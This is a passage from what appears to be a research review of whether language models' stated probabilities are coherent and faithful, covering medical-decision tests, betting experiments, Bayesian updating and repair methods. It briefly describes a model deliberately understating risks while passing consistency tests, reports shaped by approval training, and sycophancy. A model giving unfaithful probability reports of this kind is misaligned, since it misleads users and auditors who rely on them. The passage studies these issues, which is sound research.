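The monotonicity condition concerns how choices change as the stated probability rises. For each action a, let dₐ be how much better the action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The expected value of the action rises by 0.1 × dₐ when the probability rises by 0.1, so actions with a high d become more attractive relative to those with a low d. If qₐ(p) is the share of cases at probability p in which the model picks action a, then the average

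m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

should never fall as p rises.

With two actions, this means the share of "yes" diagnoses must only rise or only fall as the probability increases. A model that said "yes" to 20% of patients at a probability of 0.2, 70% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.8 would fail the test whatever its preferences. With three or more actions, the tester doesn't know the values of d, so a linear program searches for any set of values that would make m(p) rise steadily. If no such values exist, no preferences can explain the model's choices.

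### What it takes to pass

Yamin and colleagues prove that a set of data satisfies both conditions if and only if it could have been produced by an agent of the kind they assume whose credences equal the stated probabilities. To show that the conditions are sufficient, they construct such an agent and have it choose each action as often as the model did at each stated probability. The independence condition ensures that the agent's choices have the same relation to illness as the model's, and the monotonicity condition ensures that some preferences would lead to those choices.

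Passing the tests therefore shows only that the stated probabilities could be the model's credences. Suppose a model always states the square of its credence and diagnoses illness when the credence reaches 0.5. It states 0.25 at that threshold, so it looks like an honest agent that considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm. Both conditions hold because the stated number determines the choice. A model that deliberately understated every risk in this way would also pass, so the tests can't rule out deception.

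A model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would also satisfy the independence condition, as Yamin and colleagues point out. It would satisfy the monotonicity condition too, because the share of each choice would be the same at every probability.

### Four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. The structural heart disease cases came from hospital records, and the diabetes cases came from a US health survey. For fever and colic in children, a paediatrics expert had built networks of probabilities linking symptoms to causes. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers asked about each case five times. The models could answer "yes" or "no", or defer the decision, and the prompt included no information about the consequences of errors.

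To measure how much extra information the choices carried, the researchers trained a program to predict the choices from the stated probability alone, then from the stated probability and the true diagnosis. The table shows the percentage by which adding the true diagnosis reduced the program's prediction error (log loss). Under the independence condition, the reduction should be zero.

| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
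|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Colic | 11.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fever | 4.7 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 12.3 |

For comparison, the reduction in the example with 100 patients would be 39%. If the model had instead diagnosed 15 of the 30 ill patients and 16 of the 70 healthy ones, the reduction would be 5.6%, close to GPT-5's average of 5.2% with high reasoning. Yamin and colleagues call the deviations mild for many tasks and models. That seems fair, but a 5% reduction can still mean that the model diagnoses ill patients about twice as often as healthy ones with the same stated probability.

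GPT-5 did better with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning in all four settings, but it didn't beat the other models in every setting. A second measure, conditional mutual information, showed a violation for every model in every setting, though the size often differed from that given by the first measure. The largest value of conditional mutual information was for Llama on colic, where the true diagnosis barely improved the predictions.

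The researchers also gave the prediction program the patient's symptoms, to allow for preferences that vary between patients. Adding the true diagnosis still gave a statistically significant improvement in 12 of the 16 combinations, though in one case it was only 0.01%. The researchers interpret this as inconsistency that the symptoms don't explain, but it probably reflects how imperfectly the program learned from 200 cases. The language model saw only the symptoms, so the true diagnosis couldn't improve the predictions of a program that had fully accounted for them.

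The strongest model, GPT-5 with high reasoning, had no significant monotonicity violations in any setting. When the choice was between "yes" and "no", only Llama on diabetes violated monotonicity. Most other violations involved deferring, perhaps because deferring is a middle option between the two diagnoses.

A credence also shouldn't depend on how someone will score it. When the prompt said that squared error would determine the score, the probabilities from GPT-5 with high reasoning changed by 0.07 on average, less than they varied when the same question was repeated. Llama's changed by 0.22, more than twice as much as they varied between repeats.

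Finally, the researchers checked whether the models' probabilities obeyed the rule of total probability, using a further fact about the patient, such as another symptom. All four models were usually much less coherent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't consistently the most coherent.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

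Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, later retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The main experiment used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They obtained each model's probability both from its written answer and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the tokens for true and false. They then offered the model a bet at Metaculus's current probability, with $100 to spend.

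Here the prompt states the preferences. In one version the model should maximise the logarithm of its money, which leads to the Kelly rule. If the model's probability p is above the market's probability m, the best share of the money to bet on "yes" is

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

If p is below m, the best share to bet on "no" is (m − p) / m. With a market probability of 0.454 and a credence of 0.554, the model should bet $18.30 on "yes". As a warm-up, Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin with a market probability of 0.25 for heads, where the right bet is $33.33 on heads. Most models could do this. However, the warm-up prompt wrongly gave $13.30 as the right bet on "no" for a credence of 0.15 and a market probability of 0.25. The Kelly rule gives $40.

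On the real questions, no model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time. The GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Under the Kelly rule, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been. Models even bet against their own high-confidence predictions.

The betting prompt includes an instruction to form an estimate first, so some of the mismatch may come from the model betting on a new forecast. Suppose it first writes 0.44, then estimates 0.47 in the betting conversation, where the market probability is 0.454. A bet on "yes" is consistent with the new estimate but counts as a bet against the old one. Small differences of this kind can't explain bets against confident predictions.

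Pal and colleagues also found that a model tended to choose the same side of a bet whether it was maximising money or its logarithm (correlation about 0.85 to 0.90). They conclude that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the models' stated beliefs. But the example in the published betting prompt is a bet on "yes", so a general tendency to copy the example could also produce that correlation.

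### Looking things up and backing down

The later version of the paper adds a test with 400 trivia questions, in which the model could either answer or call a search tool. The researchers told the model that the tool was reliably correct and that it should search only if it was unsure. Models didn't reliably search when their confidence was low. In another test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and kept ones they were unsure about.

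Neither test requires a known threshold because, as in the monotonicity condition, only the direction matters. A model should search less and keep its answer more often as its confidence rises. Pal and colleagues sort the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculate the rank correlation between confidence and the rate of keeping the answer. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, with the rate rising from each group to the next, and −1 means the rate falls each time.

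Averaged over four datasets, the scores using token probabilities were 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for the small Llama. Rank correlations from ten groups are noisy, since their standard deviation would be 0.33 if there were no real relation. They also don't measure how large the change is, so a model whose rate of keeping its answer rose only from 50% to 51% across the groups could score 1.

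The method used to measure a model's confidence can reverse the result. On short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when confidence was measured by token probabilities and 0.64 when it was measured by sampling frequency, although the model's behaviour was the same in both calculations. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of measuring confidence may cause some of the inconsistencies.

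The three open models were also more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. Llama kept 43% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. This resembles the extra information in the diagnoses, but these figures don't control for confidence, which might explain the difference.

Good calibration didn't predict consistent betting. Across the seven models, their correlation ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the reading and the betting goal. With so few models, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero.

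### More evidence, worse forecasts

Earlier versions of the paper also tested whether models update by Bayes' rule. The researchers randomly split each patient's measurements from a diabetes dataset into two parts. They asked the model for a diagnosis based on one part, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the exact Bayesian update, calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

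The calculated and actual answers typically differed by about 24 percentage points for Llama (a mean squared gap of 0.06) and by about 33 to 50 points for the other six models (0.11 to 0.25). For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the true diagnosis less well than the first, even though it used more information.

These results are weaker evidence about credences than they appear. The models often refused to write a probability for a medical question, so the researchers used the token probabilities of "T" and "F", which post-training tends to push towards 0 or 1. A model that puts 0.99 on its preferred answer and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. The second answers could therefore score worse because the token probabilities became more extreme, even if the diagnoses improved. The prompt also required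 a single-character answer, which prevented the reasoning that helps models update correctly.

### Why the verdicts differ

Both studies find that a model's stated probabilities don't fully account for what it does, and that good calibration doesn't guarantee that they will. Their verdicts differ partly because they count different things as failures. Yamin and colleagues accept any behaviour that some preferences could explain, so a model that consistently misstates its credences can pass. Pal and colleagues specify the preferences in their betting test and compare each bet with the best one. A model that always wrote the square of its credence would often bet on the wrong side in this test. For example, if the market probability were 0.3 and its credence were 0.5, it would write 0.25, which favours "no", but bet on "yes".

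The studies also used different models and tasks. Smolin and Wilder gave each model many different prompts about the same case, including some with equivalent stakes. In separate prompts, they told the model to act if the probability was above 20%, told it that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and offered it a bet that would win four points or lose one. All three imply the same 20% threshold. Weaker models often required a higher probability before they would bet, which might reflect risk aversion. The difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison. Pal and colleagues' results for GPT-4o may therefore be weak evidence about current frontier models.

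Reasoning may also bring actions closer to beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a grid-based maze game, using probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position and its moves to infer its preferences. The value the model lost by acting against those beliefs fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. These figures are rough, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning.

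Small models still fail to act on the probabilities they state when the prompt gives the costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters on decisions from 20 datasets. In one case, unnecessary support for a student cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should offer support whenever it puts the chance of a dropout above 0.091. The researchers first asked for the probability alone, then for a probability and a decision together.

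This design separates two faults that a bet against an earlier forecast can't distinguish. A model may change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it may make a decision that doesn't follow from the probability it states in the same reply. The small models showed both faults before any extra training.

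## Why do the numbers fail to fit together?

The numbers probably fail to fit together for several reasons. Random variation between answers explains some of the incoherence, but some contradictions remain after averaging. The best-supported explanation for those is that a model works out each answer from scratch and the question influences the numbers it gives. The evidence for other proposed causes is weaker or covers only some ways of reading a probability. An argument that coherence is impossible in principle depends on an assumption that current models often violate.

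### Random variation between answers

Random variation around coherent values doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave Andrews and Sarkar the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the stock questions, and its answers were still incoherent. If variation were the cause, averaging many answers would give coherent values, and reducing the variation would reduce the incoherence.

Older models don't fit it either. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks its most likely next token, and at temperature 1. The models were incoherent at both settings, and they report that raising the temperature made the models only slightly worse.

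Variation matters more in the newer models that Potash tested. In all seven, differences between three wordings of the same question accounted for more than half of the variance in the residuals. The persistent share was largest in DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 44%. Potash asked each wording only once, so these differences reflect both chance and the effect of wording. Averaging the answers would reduce both, but not the persistent part.

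### No link between conversations

Two conversations with a model use the same weights, but the model has no access in one to what it wrote in the other. If this causes the inconsistency, asking related questions in one conversation should reduce it. When the questions were asked together, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent on the stock questions, and most of the violations in *From Prompts to Posteriors* disappeared.

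The missing link between answers can't be the whole explanation. A calculator keeps nothing from one sum to the next, yet its answers never conflict, because it applies the same procedure every time. Language models can also give consistent answers when the prompt determines what the answer should be. On Potash's machine-fault items that state every probability, no model's average residual exceeded 0.006 log-odds, even though each answer came from a separate conversation.

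Using separate conversations therefore makes the numbers inconsistent mainly when the model has to supply something itself, such as a number for "likely". A random choice adds noise, but if the choice depends on the question, so that "likely" always means 0.7 in one question and 0.6 in another, the answers conflict in the same way every time.

If this account is right, incoherence should persist more on items described in words than on items that state the numbers. Three of Potash's seven models fit this prediction. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a persistent residual of 0.35 on worded items and 0.09 on numerical ones, GPT-6.1 Sol had 0.11 and 0.01, and GLM 5.3 had 0.18 and 0. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear difference, while DeepSeek and Grok showed the opposite pattern. Most of the intervals overlap, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

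The stock experiments show more clearly how easily the surrounding text changes an answer. *Dutch Books for Language Models* reports that GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts were significantly more coherent when the prompt described a three-day horizon than when it described a two-day one, even though the next-day questions were the same.

### A few imagined samples and a pull towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths looked for a pattern in the errors. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025 and half about politics, society or technology. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, both, A without B, B without A, and either. They then combined the answers into eight sums, called probabilistic identities, each of which is zero for any coherent forecaster. One of them is

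P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

This identity adds two terms and subtracts two, while others add one or two more terms than they subtract. In people, the average is close to zero for the balanced identities, above zero for those with one extra added term, and about twice as far above zero for those with two. All four language models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

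Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models the same question five times. As with people, the answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1.

Psychologists developed the Bayesian Sampler to explain both patterns in people. It assumes that a person has coherent underlying probabilities but can't read them directly. To judge an event with underlying probability θ, the person imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation that the answer is near one half. A number β sets the strength of this prior, which has the same effect as adding β imaginary cases with the event and β without it. If the event occurs in x of the N cases, the answer is (x + β) / (N + 2β). Over many repetitions this gives

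average answer = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

Suppose the underlying probability of rain is 0.20, N is 8 and β is 1. Someone who imagines eight days, two of them wet, answers (2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.30. The average answer is (8 × 0.20 + 1) / 10 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For an event with an underlying probability of 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.14. This larger spread near the middle produces the upside-down U.

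The pull also produces the pattern in the identities. On the January day in Montreal, the chance of mild weather is 0.25 and the chance of mild weather with rain is 0.125. The underlying probabilities are coherent, but the average answers become 0.26 for rain, 0.30 for mild, 0.20 for both, 0.36 for either, 0.20 for mild without rain and 0.16 for rain without mild.

| Identity | Extra added terms | Result |
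|---|---|---|
| rain + mild − both − either | 0 | 0.26 + 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.36 = 0 |
| rain + mild without rain − either | 1 | 0.26 + 0.20 − 0.36 = 0.10 |
| mild without rain + rain without mild + both − either | 2 | 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.20 − 0.36 = 0.20 |

Each extra term adds β / (N + 2β), which is 0.10 here. With no imagined cases, every answer would be 0.5, and the last two results would be 0.5 and 1.

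This model isn't the only one that fits. In a rival theory, people use no prior but misread some of their imagined cases. If they misread one in ten, the average answer is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.8θ + 0.1, the same as above. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two theories. The upside-down U is weak evidence for either, because any number confined between 0 and 1 has little room to vary when its average is near one end.

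Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of how language models learn. By another theorem of de Finetti's, a system that predicts the next item in a sequence acts as if it were inferring a hidden quantity θ:

P(next word | prompt) = ∫ P(next word | θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ

Zhu and Griffiths take θ to be the underlying probability of the event and treat the prompt as the imagined cases. The theorem requires that the order of the items make no difference, as with coin tosses. Word order does make a difference, since "Will France beat Brazil?" and "Will Brazil beat France?" are different questions. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the condition may not hold for individual tokens, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* cites work showing that language models violate it. The derivation also assumes that the model reports θ truthfully, so it isn't evidence that stated probabilities are faithful.

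All four models are from 2023, and they had to answer with only a number. Later results fit the theory poorly. A pull towards one half moves the probabilities of a claim and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average answers should still add up to 1 (for example, 0.26 for rain and 0.74 for no rain). But when Li and colleagues measured Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for such pairs, they added up to only 0.74 on average, while the probabilities the model wrote out added up to slightly more than 1. A single prior centred away from one half could produce either total, but not both.

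The theory also predicts that the probabilities of two parts will add up to more than the probability of the whole. In the most detailed stock example, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for the two parts, 0.4000 and 0.3833, added up to less than the 0.8167 it gave to the combined range. The theory does fit one result from the decision model Jev, whose probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14, as they would with a pull of 0.14. But Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1.05 on average, instead of 1.

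Potash's data are evidence against any tendency that all models share. In six of the seven models, a lean common to all items accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual, and the rest varies from item to item. A pull towards one half would be consistent with that variation, since it can raise the residual on one item and lower it on another, but it should push every model in the same direction on any given item. On the worded chains of facts, however, DeepSeek's direct answers were on average 0.19 log-odds above the values implied by its other answers, and Gemini's were 0.32 below.

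### Training that rewards answers, not probabilities

Potash suggests, by elimination, that the incoherence comes from each model's training. But a model that builds each answer from scratch could also make errors with no common direction. Wagner and Abend give a more specific account of how training could distort probabilities.

If a coin favours heads, the best prediction for every toss is "heads", however strong the bias, so the prediction doesn't reveal the odds. If someone asks for the probability instead, the most accurate reply a forecaster can give is their own estimate. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction and consider it the sound way to get probabilities from a language model, unless developers train a separate estimator. The abstract of the conference version, *Position*, omits that exception and calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method".

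Learning from text creates another problem. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about one in ten said the Earth is flat. A model that imitated the population would give that answer about a tenth of the time, although the evidence justifies a probability near zero.

If Wagner and Abend are right, training should distort token probabilities and sampling frequencies more than stated probabilities. The evidence mostly supports this. Post-training raised the calibration error of token probabilities in the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should also sum to one. In Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities missed that sum by 0.293 on average, and stated probabilities missed it by 0.122.

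That still leaves a gap of 0.122 to explain. Wagner and Abend attribute errors in stated probabilities to limits in the model's reasoning or knowledge, not to the objective. This seems to understate the role of the usual training methods. A model does best by reporting its estimate only if the reward depends on accuracy, for example through a Brier score. Rewarding answers that people approve of trains a model to write plausible numbers. A rater who saw 0.20 for rain in one conversation and 0.30 for a mild day with rain in another could reasonably approve both. Andrews and Sarkar similarly argue that rewarding examples one at a time doesn't necessarily encourage a model to work through related events.

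The most direct evidence that the reward affects coherence comes from a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, which Andrews describes. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the training didn't target consistency. This doesn't show that ordinary post-training caused the incoherence, because any training that makes forecasts more accurate will tend to make them more coherent too.

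### Is coherence impossible in principle?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of training will fix the problem, because choosing a likely answer is a different task from estimating a probability.

Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model's confidence is split among three hypotheses about their chances. Each hypothesis is coherent, and the model's token probabilities match that split. When asked how likely A is, the model gives the answer "30%" a probability of 0.4, and "10%" and "20%" a probability of 0.3 each.

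| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always writes its likeliest answer gives 30% for A and 40% for B, both from hypothesis 1. For "A or B" it gives 30%, because the other two hypotheses agree on that number and have more combined weight than hypothesis 1. The model would therefore pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A happens and $40 for one that pays $100 if B happens, and it would sell a ticket that pays $100 if either happens for only $30. At most one of the first two tickets pays out, and the model then owes the same $100 on the third, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Drawing answers at random from the distribution would make things worse, since the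 model would then give different answers to the same question. A rational person with the same uncertainty would report the weighted averages, which are coherent.

The argument assumes that the token probabilities for different questions reflect one coherent set of hypotheses, and that no hypothesis has a weight of one half or more. If all the questions come in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and fit the next one to them, so Goldstein accepts that a conversation can be coherent even if the model isn't. He also considers whether a model might have coherent credences inside it, but replies that these wouldn't count as beliefs, because they wouldn't combine with desires to cause actions, and the model's actions would still be incoherent.

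The strongest reply is that a model that predicts the next word can still put nearly all its token probability on the weighted average. It can write "21%" with near certainty, just as it can write "4" after "2 + 2 =". A reasoning model can also work out 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% before it answers. Goldstein anticipates this reply and says that training discourages such concentrated predictions, because human text about likelihoods is varied and developers penalise extreme predictions. That may be true of pretraining, but training with rewards pushes a model towards the single best answer.

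Measurements support the reply. If GPT-OSS-120B had given its most likely answer a probability below one half, it would have given five identical answers in a row less than one time in 16. It did so on 95% of the stock questions. Most of its incoherence therefore arises where Goldstein's assumption of uncertainty fails, so his mechanism can't be the main cause. Answers from separate conversations can also agree almost exactly, as they did on Potash's numerical items. A few exact results undermine the claim that the architecture makes coherent forecasts impossible, but they don't refute Goldstein's title, since ideal rationality requires coherence on every question and he does establish that next-word prediction doesn't guarantee it.

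### Are the tests at fault?

Some of the contradictions may come from the questions. Two versions of a question can differ in meaning, as "block" and "strike down" do in one test of forecasts about US courts. Text added to a prompt can also carry information. Andrews and Sarkar concede, for example, that a user's optimism about a stock might have some basis. Language models also write many of the question sets, so those sets contain mistakes.

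Potash's chains of facts suggest how common such mistakes are. Gemini 3.8 Flash split 1,500 claims into parts, replaced the real names with invented ones and kept 908 after checking its own work. Claude then rejected 59 (6.5%) of those. Potash argues that any remaining errors would affect the correct answers but not the coherence scores. This is largely right, because the law of total probability holds for any two claims, whether or not the parts add up to the original. The argument would fail if a sentence meant to deny a claim didn't deny exactly that claim. Such cases are probably rare, because the models' probabilities for the alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of one.

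Paleka and colleagues' checks are more vulnerable to faulty questions, because GPT-4o wrote both the combined questions and their resolution rules. Such faults could explain some of o1-mini's failures. But its average negation score was equivalent to giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.75, and small gaps in the rules wouldn't produce an inconsistency that large.

The ambiguity of "or" in English would not produce the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found. If a model read "rain or mild" as "one but not both", its answer for "either" would be too low and the identities would come out positive. In the Montreal example, all three would be off by the same 0.125. The models instead showed the human pattern, in which the balanced identities stay near zero and the deviation doubles with the second extra term.

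More fundamentally, Wagner and Abend argue that some tests compare quantities that were never supposed to match. For example, a model should complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" about as often as people do. But if someone asks which word is most likely to come next, it should answer "are" every time. An earlier study treated the difference between these two probabilities as a failure. Wagner and Abend raise the same objection to comparing a model's hedges with how often it repeats an answer.

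This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement between readings as dishonesty. But it doesn't excuse a model that gives six different answers to the same question and writes that it is nearly certain of each. The objection also doesn't apply to contradictions between stated probabilities. It barely affects the stock results, because the relations between the ranges hold by construction and a phone battery carries no information about a share price. It also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Chinese blockade of Taiwan a 35% chance and no blockade an 88% chance.

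### Unfaithful or only unreliable?

Random variation makes a model unreliable. If its credence in rain is 0.20 and it writes 0.15 one day and 0.25 the next, each report is off by 0.05, but their average is faithful.

A model can also be faithful if it works out each answer afresh. It may form a credence during each conversation and report it accurately, even if the next conversation produces a different one. Multiplying the two numbers then gives a bad result, although both reports are honest. But if the model has a settled credence and the question changes only what it writes, the reports are unfaithful.

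The pull towards one half raises the same problem. If it is part of how a model forms its opinion, then the model's credence in rain is 0.26, and writing 0.26 is faithful. If the model's credence is 0.20 and the pull affects only the report, then 0.26 is unfaithful, and averaging won't correct it.

Training for approval is the clearest way for a model's estimates to become unfaithful, because it can change the number the model outputs without changing its credence. Goldstein's mechanism would have a similar effect, since a model whose overall credence in A is 21% would give 30% as its estimate. On his view, however, such a model may have no credences to report.

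A model's decisions can help us tell some of these cases apart. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder examined, one stated probability predicted other behaviour nearly as well as all the remaining answers together, so large random errors can't be common in those models. That test could miss a pull towards one half in the stated probabilities, but the pull should show up when a decision depends on a threshold. If a model is told to cancel an outdoor event when the chance of rain exceeds 23%, and it writes 0.26 but has a credence of 0.20, it will let the event go ahead.

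## Can the probabilities be made coherent, and does that make them faithful?

A short calculation can make a fixed set of probabilities coherent, but this doesn't make them faithful and can make them less so. Training, by contrast, changes how a model arrives at its probabilities, though so far researchers have shown this mostly on narrow tasks. LawZero's Predictor, the most ambitious plan, has a detailed argument behind it but no experiments.

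### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The simplest repair replaces the model's answers with the nearest coherent set, without changing the model. Suppose a model gives a January day in Montreal a 0.15 chance of being mild and rainy, a 0.10 chance of being cold and rainy, and a 0.40 chance of rain. Every rainy day is either mild or cold, so the first two numbers should add up to 0.40, but they add up to 0.25. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the repair raises each of the first two numbers by 0.05 and lowers the chance of rain by 0.05.

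| Claim | Stated | Repaired | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and wet | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Cold and wet | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The repaired numbers have a total squared error 0.0075 lower than the stated ones, whatever the weather turns out to be, but only the total is sure to improve. If the real chances are those in the last column, the repair brings the rain forecast closer to the truth but triples the error on each of the parts, from 0.025 to 0.075, so the original answer gave a better estimate of the chance of a cold, wet day.

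The repair can also make faithful answers unfaithful. If the model's credences are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.25, it misreported only the chance of rain. Two of its three answers were faithful before the repair, and none is afterwards. A program can't identify the misreported answer from the numbers alone. The repaired values also depend on how distance is measured, and a logarithmic measure gives 0.195, 0.132 and 0.327.

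Paleka and colleagues built a version of this repair for forecasts of world events. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates questions that are logically related to the original, gets the model's forecast for each, and finds the trades that guarantee the largest profit against those forecasts. The prices after the trades become the new forecasts. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the correction but not on other checks, and the forecasts did not become more accurate.

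The last result is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a more accurate coherent alternative, because the theorem is about the total score on all the related questions, while users care about the one they asked. A repair can let a poor forecast for a generated question make a good one less accurate, as happened with the cold, wet day. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models, since making a model's answers consistent doesn't give it the knowledge that made other models accurate.

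### Recovering probabilities from inside the model

Another kind of repair is to look for coherent probabilities in the model's activations. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried this with questions about dice, whose true answers they could calculate. They paired 1,728 questions, such as the probability of rolling a 5, with questions about the complementary event, such as rolling any number other than 5. For each question they took an embedding, here the activations in the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the question's final token.

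Zhu and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each embedding into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the embedding from that list. They also flipped the sign of the first number and trained the networks to produce the embedding of the complementary question from the changed list. The first number must therefore encode what distinguishes an event from its complement. They treat it as the event's log-odds, z.

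Reversing the sign of z turns a probability P into 1 − P, so a pair's two probabilities add up to one whenever the networks give its questions opposite values of z. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the ones the model writes. The table gives the results for 480 new pairs.

| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
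| Stated probabilities | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the sign flip | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones. But dividing each stated probability by its pair's total improved coherence even more and required no access to the model's activations. Neither method reduced the error on the new questions.

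Dividing by the total is also a poor way to make a pair of probabilities coherent. Suppose a model gives 0.1 for an event and 0.4 for its complement. Division changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, while the nearest coherent pair is 0.35 and 0.65. If the true chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the total squared error is 0.25 for the original pair, 0.32 after division and 0.125 for the nearest coherent pair. For the 480 pairs, an average gap of 0.137 implies that using the nearest coherent pair would have cut the mean squared error from 0.093 to 0.088 or less.

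A learned repair can fail badly on new questions, as the linear probe did. Its answers were almost perfectly accurate on the dice it was trained on, and its paired probabilities summed to one with an error of only 0.0006. On new dice, its answers were useless and the error rose to 0.854.

The method probably does not recover what the model believes. Most of the coherence disappeared when Zhu and colleagues left out the sign flip, so the training created most of it. Their method also assumes that z follows a standard bell curve, which puts 95% of the probabilities between about 0.12 and 0.88, so the scale of the recovered numbers comes partly from that assumption.

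### Training on coherence

Betz and Richardson provided early evidence in 2023 that training can improve coherence. According to Andrews, they used self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to make the probabilities of models trained on synthetic data more coherent. In 2026, Kim and colleagues used a self-consistency penalty to reduce violations of the rule that forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction.

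Andrews proposes a more general penalty but hasn't tested it. A program would generate sets of events with known logical relations, collect the model's probabilities for them, and penalise the model by the guaranteed profit that the linear program finds. The penalty would be 0.05 for the three Montreal forecasts, and calculating it requires no outcomes or human ratings. Andrews also suggests describing the same events in several ways, and using a second model to search for sets that the first one gets wrong.

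The penalty doesn't show which answer is wrong, so a model could eliminate the penalty by changing the chance of rain to 0.25 or by writing 0 for all three claims. Andrews accepts that a coherent model's probabilities could be arbitrary and wants the penalty to supplement other training signals.

Another of Andrews's proposed penalties comes closer to testing faithfulness. The model would divide a budget, at varying prices, among assets that pay out in different circumstances, such as a wet day or a dry one. A theorem by Echenique and Saito gives the exact condition under which one set of beliefs and one attitude to risk can explain all the choices. Checking this condition would catch a model that writes coherent probabilities but chooses without any stable beliefs. A tester would still have to compare the beliefs implied by the choices with the written probabilities.

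Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that many failures persist because standard training scores each answer separately. They propose adding a term that scores related answers together:

maximise L + λ × (average consistency of related answers)

L rewards agreement with known answers or other external feedback, and λ sets how much consistency matters. Without L, a model could learn to avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. Pres and colleagues also cite a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study such problems.

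Training can make a model agree with its descriptions of itself in two ways. Suppose a model writes 0.30 for a patient's risk of heart disease but makes decisions as if the risk were 0.10. Training could change the written number to 0.10, so that the model reports the belief that was already guiding its decisions. Or training could make the model act on 0.30. The written number would then be faithful too, but only because training had changed the belief, so an auditor would learn nothing from it about what the original model believed.

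### Teaching a model to update

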